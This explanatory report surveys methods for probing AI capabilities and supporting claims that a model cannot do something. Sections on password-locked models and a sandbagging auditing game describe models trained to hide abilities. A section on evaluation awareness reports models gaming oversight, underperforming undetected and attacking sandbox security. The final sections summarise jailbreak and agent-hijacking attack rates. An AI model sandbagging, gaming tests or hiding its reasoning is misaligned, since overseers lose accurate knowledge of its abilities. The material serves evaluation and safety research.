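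An evaluator who already has a benchmark can use the target's mistakes on it to direct the search. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) first run the target on a benchmark and save its answers and written reasoning. The tester reads a selection of right and wrong answers, states a hypothesis about where the target fails, and writes a new question to test it. AI judges check that the question is sound. The method keeps varied questions that the target gets wrong, groups them by weakness, and gives each weakness a short description, such as "incorporates hypothetical scenarios" for legal questions.

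The researchers profiled o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in six areas. Harassment and attacks on safeguards were among them, so only some of the results concern ability. The clearest of those come from a forecasting test that doesn't need an answer key. A forecaster gives three probabilities: a for event A, b for event B if A happens, and c for both. Consistency requires that ab = c. The test measures the violation as

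v = |ab − c| / √(D + β), where D = ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c)

and β is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model gives A a 60% chance, B a 50% chance if A happens, and both together a 50% chance. The last figure should be 30%. Here D is 0.40, so v is about 0.2/0.63, or 0.32.

The tester started with the 10 questions, from an existing set of 100, on which the target was least consistent. It kept writing new questions, with feedback on each, until it had 30 with a violation above 0.30, and then wrote 30 more like them. The target made five forecasts for each question to reduce the effect of chance. Among other weaknesses, the tester found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing too closely with progress towards artificial general intelligence.

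Seeing the target's reasoning helped the tester write harder legal questions, but it generally made no difference on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Weaker models usually also failed questions written for strong ones. Producing about 50 successful questions takes roughly a million input tokens.

Brown and colleagues admit that the questions are noisier than those of an ordinary benchmark. People checked the invented personal profiles in the harassment test, but the legal questions needed expert checking more. One example in the paper concerns a merger contract that requires a company's statements to be true, except for errors too small to seriously harm the company. In the tester's answer key, the statements must be accurate "without regard to any exceptions", which seems plainly wrong. A search for failures tends to collect questions with wrong answer keys, because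 a target that answers them correctly gets marked wrong.

### What grader errors do to a long search

Even a good grader can produce mostly false findings when real failures are rare. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 probes and the target really fails on 50 of them. The grader catches 95% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
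| Real failures | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Other answers | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

Only 19% of the roughly 247 flags are on bad answers. The grader judges about 98% of all answers correctly, but good answers outnumber bad ones 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces most of the flags. The same calculation applies to a search for rare successes by a system that usually fails.

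More probing with the same grader doesn't raise the share of flags that are real, since true and false flags grow at the same rate. A second grader could raise it a lot. If the second grader had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, both would flag about 45 real failures and 4 false ones, so 92% of the flags they shared would be real. But graders often misjudge the same ambiguous answers. If half of the 199 false flags came from answers that any AI grader would wrongly flag, only about 31% of the shared flags would be real.

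Checking flags by hand is therefore usually worth the effort. At five minutes each, 247 flags take about 20 hours, far less than reading 10,000 answers would. This doesn't recover the two or three failures that the grader missed, and reading a random sample of the unflagged answers would be very unlikely to find them.

The best remedy is to search using tasks for which a program can compute the right answer. A tester can ask for a sorting program and run it on a thousand lists, or set a puzzle whose solution is easy to check. This limits the search to abilities that programs can grade, a limit shared by fixed tests graded the same way.

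### Items that a model passes half the time

A search for failures can drift towards questions so hard that every model fails them. The best questions for measuring a model's ability are those it has an even chance of answering correctly, as in an adaptive test.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduces Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for items that the target passes about half the time and places them on a difficulty scale shared by all models. It uses the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which every item has a discrimination of 1.

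The method first builds the scale. Each item combines a basic request, such as a short writing task, with up to three changes that make it harder, such as a word limit. Nine freely downloadable reference models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, attempt 500 random combinations 40 times each. The method keeps an item if at least one reference model passes it 20–80% of the time, then estimates the difficulty of the kept items.

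A new model takes an adaptive test from this bank. If its ability appears to lie outside the range of the reference models, the method searches for new items. It gives each one a reward of

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the share of attempts that the target passes. An item passed half the time earns 1, one passed 80% of the time earns 0.4, and one that the target always passes earns nothing. When items turn out too easy, the search adds more of the changes that increase difficulty, and when they are too hard, it uses fewer. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, which puts them on the same scale.

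Wang and colleagues applied this to four areas. Three concern behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, and resisting pressure to change a correct answer. AI graders score these three, and the researchers warn that repeated trials don't remove a grader's systematic errors. The fourth area, following instructions with several constraints, is closest to an ability. Programs grade it, for example by counting words, so its results depend less on an AI grader's opinion.

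The search was tested with each of the nine reference models as the target. In the instruction-following area, the items found for each model had an average predicted pass rate between 35% and 56%, where the ideal is 50%. Stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

The researchers then tested five models from developers not in the reference set. The ability estimates for these models were less precise than the reported standard errors suggest. For IBM's granite-4.1-8b, the short adaptive test gave an instruction-following ability of 0.06, while the full item bank gave 0.56. On an item with a difficulty of 0, those values predict pass rates of about 51% and 64%. Falcon-H1R-7B was estimated at 1.38, above the range of the reference models. After the search added new items, its estimate rose to 1.76, with a stated standard error of only 0.03. That standard error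 accounts for chance in the answers but assumes the items' difficulties are known exactly.

The method also works less well for models much stronger than its reference set. All nine reference models might fail the items that a leading model passes half the time, and then the reference models' answers can't show how difficult those items are. The evaluator would need to add stronger reference models, which makes the scale more expensive to maintain.

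### Items that only looked hard

Any search that keeps the worst results will also keep some that are bad only by chance. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 types of question, the target gets 30% of every type wrong, and the evaluator tries five questions of each type. By chance alone, the target will fail all five questions on two or three types and at least four on about 31. Reporting those 31 types as weak spots would be a mistake, because the target is no worse at them than at the others.

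The first remedy is to test the selected items again with fresh questions and report only the second result. In this example, the error rate would fall back to about 30%. Re-testing requires equivalent questions, which a template can provide. A template for finding the shortest path across a grid, for instance, can produce any number of grids of the same size.

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) builds the protection into the search. The program keeps a confidence interval for the target's error rate on each template. It alternates between testing the template with the highest error rate so far and testing whichever other template has the highest upper end to its interval. It regularly adds new templates, half chosen at random and half with a model that predicts which ones will be hard. When the lower end of a template's interval passes a threshold, such as a 90% error rate,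 the program certifies the template as hard and spends the remaining budget on others.

Certifying with 95% confidence that a template's error rate is above 90% takes 29 wrong answers in a row if the evaluator chose the template in advance, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the evaluator picks the worst of 1,000 templates, it takes 94 wrong answers in a row, because a simple correction for the number of chances divides the 0.05 by 1,000.

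Lundy and colleagues gave the program 20,000 questions for each of three benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 nano as the target. They then kept testing the worst templates until each had at least 200 results. On an arithmetic and logic benchmark and a grid benchmark, the ten worst templates had average error rates above 99%, while the templates picked by uniform random sampling averaged below 98%. The small gap suggests that many templates were too hard for this small model. A clearer advantage of the program is that the re-tested error rates of the top 100 templates on those two benchmarks all fell inside the intervals it had originally calculated.

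The definition of "hard" also changed what the search found. When the researchers gave extra weight to failures on simple problems, only 6 of the 100 worst templates stayed the same. The original search had mostly found long, complicated problems that a small model could be expected to fail. The second search found shallow problems that the model also usually failed, which are more informative to a developer.

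The other methods deal with luck to different degrees. Lu and colleagues rely on five attempts per task, and Brown and colleagues average five forecasts. Wang and colleagues checked for luck more directly by estimating the difficulty of each new item without the answers of the model it was written for. The items found for stronger models were still harder, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 in the four areas, so luck alone doesn't explain the original result.

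### Petri and Bloom look for tendencies

Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, released in late 2025, use AI testers to study propensities. In Petri, a researcher writes a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the target model might call, often over many turns, and a judge model scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception and flattery. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, writes many different scenarios to test for it, and measures how often and how strongly it appears.

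In Petri's first published tests, some models tried to report a company's supposed wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. This is evidence of what the models choose to do, but little evidence of how well they could investigate a company.

Searches for abilities need different safeguards from searches for tendencies. A real success shows that the target has an ability, however strange the prompt. But a measured rate of deception or flattery depends on which situations the tester invented, and it may mislead if the target realised they were fake. When Anthropic compared Bloom's judges with human ratings of 40 conversations, the best judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people. This supports the scoring but doesn't show that the scenarios resemble real use.

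### People and automated testers on the same targets

Direct comparisons of people and automated testers have mostly concerned safeguards, and two of the best known reached different conclusions. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), by Li, Han and colleagues, tested defended models against experienced human red-teamers. People got past the defences in over 70% of cases, whereas automated attacks using a single message had succeeded in fewer than 10%. People also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from models that developers had trained to forget it.

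The human testers had an important advantage because they could hold a conversation and adapt to the replies. The study is therefore good evidence that single-message attacks miss a lot, but weaker evidence that people outperform automated testers that can also hold a conversation.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, analysed over 214,000 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation did best on challenges that rewarded systematic exploration. On some challenges that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded manually were often about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

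Only 5.2% of the users chose to automate their attempts. They may have been more skilled than the others, or may have automated the challenges that were suited to automation, so automation may not explain the whole 22-point gap. A fairer comparison would assign testers to methods at random and give each method the same budget.

For capability testing, the results suggest using automated testers to cover many variations and people to propose new directions. An evaluator can also give a human tester's discovery to an automated tester to test how far it extends. For example, if a person finds that a model can solve one unusual type of puzzle, the automated tester can vary the puzzle's size, wording and rules a thousand times.

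### Narrow search

An automated tester that is rewarded for every failure it finds will repeat whatever worked. When Perez and colleagues trained their tester with a strong reward for offensive replies, most of its questions came to include the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The questions had a high success rate but covered a very narrow range.

An archive with a novelty filter reduces this problem, although the results depend on how the filter measures novelty. Lundy and colleagues tried penalizing templates similar to those the program had already certified. On the arithmetic and logic benchmark, the search certified 81 templates without the penalty, all in arithmetic, and 46 with it, including six linear equations. Whether the penalty is worth using depends on whether the evaluator wants more templates or more variety.

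Even a search with a penalty can change only what its designers allowed it to change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their items come from a limited collection of requests and ways to make them harder. Letting a model write tasks freely, as Lu and colleagues do, removes that limit but makes grading harder.

### The choice of tester

The tester model can affect a result more than the target does. Brown and colleagues had two testers search for inconsistent forecasts by the same two targets. These are the average violations, where a higher number means less consistent forecasts:

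| Target | Llama-3.1-70B as tester | DeepSeek-R1 as tester |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Changing the tester nearly doubled the violations, while changing the target made a much smaller difference. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, and Llama with itself, would conclude that GPT-4o was far less consistent (0.62 against 0.37). When both models were tested with the same tester, whichever it was, GPT-4o was slightly more consistent.

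The tester also affects what kinds of tasks a search finds. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o to test GPT-4o, the archive held 2,873 tasks instead of 1,330. Many of the new tasks were abstract combinations of fields, such as music composition inspired by quantum physics. GPT-4o passed at least 75% of the tasks in every group, whereas it had passed only 55% of the advanced mathematics tasks written by a copy of itself. This does not show that GPT-4o performed better, because the tasks were different and it is unclear what counts as a correct answer to some of them.

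Repeating the search with the same tester is therefore not enough of a check. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles produced similar collections of tasks, but they could all share the same blind spots. Lu and colleagues suggest using several different testers, which would let the evaluator see which findings recur across testers and which depend on one tester's tendencies.

To compare targets, the evaluator can pool the tasks from several testers and give the whole pool to every target, which turns the results of the search into a fixed test. Lu and colleagues did a simple version of this by giving the 1,330 tasks written for GPT-4o to the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Llama did worse than GPT-4o in nearly every area, with the narrowest gaps in creative writing. The tester had adjusted the tasks to GPT-4o's level, so a fair pool should include tasks written for each target. When GPT-4o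 wrote a new set for Llama, Llama passed 28% of the tasks in the main puzzle group, while GPT-4o had passed 70% of those in its own. The difference between these scores doesn't measure the gap between the models, because they were solving different puzzles.

A tester weaker than its target may be unable to write hard questions or recognise good answers. This will often be the case when the target is a new leading model, which has few equals. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by using tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, such as puzzles, or consistency checks that need no answer key. A copy of the target can also serve as the tester, but it may accept mistakes it would make itself.

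Models can also test each other. Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) describe a tournament of 52 models in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*. In one game, a model writes questions aimed at its opponent's weak points. It wins a chip when the opponent answers wrongly, loses one when the opponent is right, and can change its approach after each round. The questions get harder as the models improve, so such a game shouldn't saturate as a fixed test does. But a model's result depends on which opponents it meets, and it can win either by knowing the answers or by asking good questions. To measure only how well models answer, an evaluator should have them all face the same set of questioners.

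## Supporting a claim that a system cannot do something

When testers search for a dangerous ability and find nothing, the developer still has to decide whether the model lacks it, and release decisions often depend on this. A developer that wants to offer a model to the public with ordinary safeguards needs evidence that the model can't, for example, break into well-protected computers by itself. A developer that overestimates the model's abilities wastes time and money on precautions, while one that underestimates them releases a dangerous model with too little protection.

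Nobody can test every reasonable set of conditions, so the evidence that a system cannot do something is always a failed search for conditions under which it can. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a prompt as reasonable only if it does not supply the ability. By that standard, it is reasonable to ask a model to act as a professional translator but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

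### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model attempts a task 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%.

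A run of failures is a weak guarantee that a model cannot do a task if someone can repeat the task many times. A model with a 4% success rate has about a 9% chance of failing 60 times in a row, but a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing a success, the evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

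The rule also covers only tasks and conditions like those in the test. If the 60 attempts are five tries at each of 12 tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the evaluator has only 12 independent results. The upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can solve is then about 22%. Similarly, 60 failures with a bad prompt limit the success rate only for that prompt, so the evaluator has to improve the conditions rather than run another thousand attempts with it.

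### Prompts, tools and more attempts

Improving prompts takes less effort than other forms of elicitation. Small differences in wording can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. But there is no systematic way to search all possible prompts, so a system's failure under prompting alone is weak evidence that it cannot do a task.

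Tools take more work because someone has to build and test the software around the model, called a harness, but they can change the result greatly. A new harness raised one model's ARC-AGI-3 score by 80 points, and five weeks of work on an agent raised GPT-4o's score on a set of hacking challenges from 40% to 92%.

The next step is to allow more attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers per run on five benchmarks. One version gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, while the other confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Scores counted the best answer in each run, and on every benchmark they rose by 6 to 17 percentage points between the first answer and the last. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many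 fields, where further answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it.

Whether the larger gain is relevant depends on the task. An attacker can run an attack program to see if it works, so the version with feedback is realistic for hacking. But someone who asks a model a medical question usually can't tell which of ten answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

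### How scores rise with the computing budget

Evaluators normally stop an agent after a set number of tokens, so a failure may mean only that it ran out. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget that evaluators typically use on each benchmark with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
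| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising, since their budgets less than doubled. But on HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models.

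The evidence is strongest for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five runs at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite would therefore cost roughly $3,500 per model, which an institute or a large developer can afford.

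An evaluator can check whether the budget was large enough by looking at how steeply the score is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in score, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, the slope is 2/0.301, or 6.6 points. A slope below 1 is treated as a plateau. On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

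A plateau near zero is better evidence of inability. McFadyen and colleagues report one for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. The model seems to have reached the limit of its ability, but the plateau could be due to the harness.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens, and serious attacks tend to be long. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a hacking task, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish it with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million, AISI's earlier limit for its other hacking tasks, would have concluded that no model could finish the task.

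The same post estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI elsewhere gives the longest task in this suite as 12 hours. But the increase is too large for extrapolation alone to explain, and one earlier model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

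AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget at which each success costs least. That budget is sensible for estimating what a task normally costs, but it may be too low to support a claim that a system cannot do the task. An attacker who badly wants one success might pay ten times that much for it.

Findings that a model cannot do something also go out of date. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but AISI later measured a 73% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview (versions saved at different points in training), and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A claim that a model cannot do something should therefore specify the exact version as well as the budget.

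### Recovering an ability that someone has hidden

Further training is the most expensive method and requires access to the model's parameters or to a training service, but it can bring out abilities that no known prompt reveals. To measure how well it does this, researchers need models with a hidden ability whose true level they already know.

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password in programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

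In the three tasks with longer answers, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often restored performance in others. Some small models that had been password-locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked afterwards, but they also recovered.

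Good examples may not exist for an ability that goes beyond what people can do. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This often worked for programming but worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. So if training without good examples fails to improve a model, that is only limited evidence that the model lacks the ability.

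Training can also teach a model something new. If one example produces a large improvement, the model could probably do most of the task already, but this is much less clear if the improvement takes 10,000 examples. Whether the model already had the ability matters less for release decisions when outsiders can train the model themselves, as they can if the developer publishes its parameters or a thief copies them.

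### An auditing game

The password experiments tested whether researchers could recover an ability they knew was there, but a real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which means a model concealing what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. The other three were ordinary, except that two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

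The second team first had 160 person-hours to read answers, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Its verdict counted as correct if it gave an underperforming model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an ordinary model at most 50%:

| Model | Truth | Suspicion without training | Suspicion with training |
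|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Ordinary | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Ordinary | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Ordinary | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than the average result of tossing a coin. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. Yew was a small public model with extra layers that did nothing, but it looked large, so the team expected more of it and mistook its real limits for sandbagging. The game's rules may also have encouraged exaggerated probabilities, since moderate suspicion of a model that was sandbagging earned nothing.

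Prompting did not separate the two groups. The evaluators tried 16 instructions, including some that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. Some ordinary models improved more than Cedar did. Measurements of internal activity did point to Cedar, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough.

Training on one correct answer worked much better, taking Cedar above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks during the game, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. The method therefore recovered the hidden performance of both underperforming models.

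It was less useful for detecting sandbagging, because ordinary models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a difficult science test. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, since their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Oak's 35-point gain was also much larger than the 13 points it gained with its password, so some of the improvement may not have been hidden ability.

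For an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, the relevant score is the one after light training, whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for removing possible sandbagging. The training has to use the task being evaluated, because training on other tasks did not restore performance in a model that underperformed on only one kind of task. For some dangerous tasks, evaluators may not have a correct answer to train on. The experiment also had only two underperforming models, both made from the same original model, and an ability hidden with a password may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals for its own reasons.

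### Models that recognise a test

Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models recognised evaluations and behaved differently in them. If a model performs worse when it believes it is being tested, a failure is hard to interpret, because recognising a test does not reduce what the model can do.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time in ordinary use but always fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured success rate would be 2%, so it would have a 30% chance of failing 60 tests in a row. An evaluator who saw those 60 failures would conclude that the true rate is below 5%.

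Models can recognise fixed tests because the formats are reused and public items may have appeared in their training data. Probing can avoid familiar items, but a long series of odd or escalating requests may also look like a test. If the model recognises the test early, its later answers can mislead a tester who uses them to choose what to try next. More realistic tasks should help with both methods, but testers can't easily be sure that the tasks look realistic to the model.

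Researchers can look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" for acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, and only this behavior directly spoils a score.

Both measures miss whatever the model does not write down, so they give minimum rates. This limitation is serious for Astra because OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. This is evidence that Astra can do so when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

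Evaluation awareness also affects how to interpret a result of zero. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

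### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Even if a model behaves the same way in use as in tests, it will receive far more requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the results of a few hundred requests to try to predict what will happen over many more. Their method uses how close each request came to producing the behaviour, while the rule of three uses only the number of failures.

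A request's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A request that gets a harmless answer ten times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so one forecasting method predicts the highest probability in a larger set of requests.

The researchers convert each probability p to a score:

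ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method fits a straight line between ψ and ln n for the ten highest scores, where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least that high, and extends the line to larger n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line for many kinds of data.

In practice, this means that −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

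| Request | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

An evaluator who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would probably have seen nothing wrong. Yet according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 requests is likely to include at least one that produces the behaviour about once in 50 answers.

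Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

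These experiments mostly measured whether safeguards would fail, not whether the models had an ability. The same approach might work for tasks that a model solves only rarely, but that would need its own test. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but real attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail. The experiments used sets of up to 100,000 distinct requests, whereas a public model can receive billions a day.

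### A trial that found no clear difference

Some claims of inability are about what people can do with a model's help. AI models now outperform experts on some written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes manual skill, and novices may not know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results.

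The trial had 153 participants. Its main measure was whether they completed the whole series of tasks, which 5.2% of those with access to language models did, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were almost equal in size, these percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better. The result is therefore compatible with a model raising the success rate from 6.6% to over 12%. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

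A further analysis pooling the laboratory tasks estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had an effect anywhere in between. The trial therefore did not establish whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference.

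The trial did provide evidence against a very large effect. If the models had enabled half of the novices to finish, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. This evidence applies only to novices using mid-2025 models in their own way. It doesn't show what an expert could get from the same models or what novices could do with newer ones.

### "Cannot rule out"

When OpenAI assessed Astra, it decided that it could no longer claim inability. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for computer security if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level, and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

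On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework also required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

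OpenAI said its evidence was no longer good enough to claim that Astra couldn't do these things, so it took precautions. It did not claim that Astra could do them. This seems the right way to handle the uncertainty when a mistake could be very harmful. If a developer had to prove a dangerous ability before restricting a model, it might keep using the model without enough protection while it looked for proof.

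On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. A perfect score can't support any claim about what a model is unable to do, and this one might have been due to leaked answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unreported flaws.

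Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. This is strong evidence that Astra can attack such systems. One browser and one operating system may not amount to the "many" systems in OpenAI's definition, so the conclusion still involves some judgement.

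OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. These ratings are harder to support than Astra's because they imply that the models could not do what the Critical level describes. AISI's results suggest that anyone relying on these ratings should ask how many tokens each model could use per task and whether its scores were still rising when the tests stopped.

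## Using both methods on one system and reporting the results

OpenAI used both methods to rate Astra. The model saturated a fixed test, and experts then searched for attacks that no test contained. The two methods were used on different tasks, so the results don't show how much the change of method mattered. An older experiment by government testers does show this, because the testers changed only the attacks and kept the model and the type of task the same.

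### Known attacks and new ones

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The hijack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, measured how often hijacks succeeded against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers were from the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and is now CAISSI, the NIST centre that helped to build DualChem.

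They started with AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated jobs in four settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) with ready-made attacks. The strongest of these succeeded 11% of the time, and the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had. The testers and red-teamers from AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office jobs and scored them on the rest, so exploiting the details of one job would not raise the score. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without adaptation.

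CAISI then tested the effect of repeated attempts on five hidden tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The gain would have been larger if every scenario had been equally easy to attack, so some must have been much harder than others. The 57% and the 81% come from different sets of tasks, so they don't form a single progression from 11% upwards.

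The average also doesn't show how serious each hijack would be. Getting the agent to run a malicious program worked often and could have allowed further attacks. Stealing a large amount of data worked much less often but would do far more harm than sending a stray email.

Like Gray Swan's 2025 competition, this experiment measured resistance, not ability. The 11% is evidence that this model resists the published attacks fairly well, and the 81% is evidence that people who study the model can usually hijack it in such jobs. A customer who saw only the 11% would probably have trusted the agent too much.

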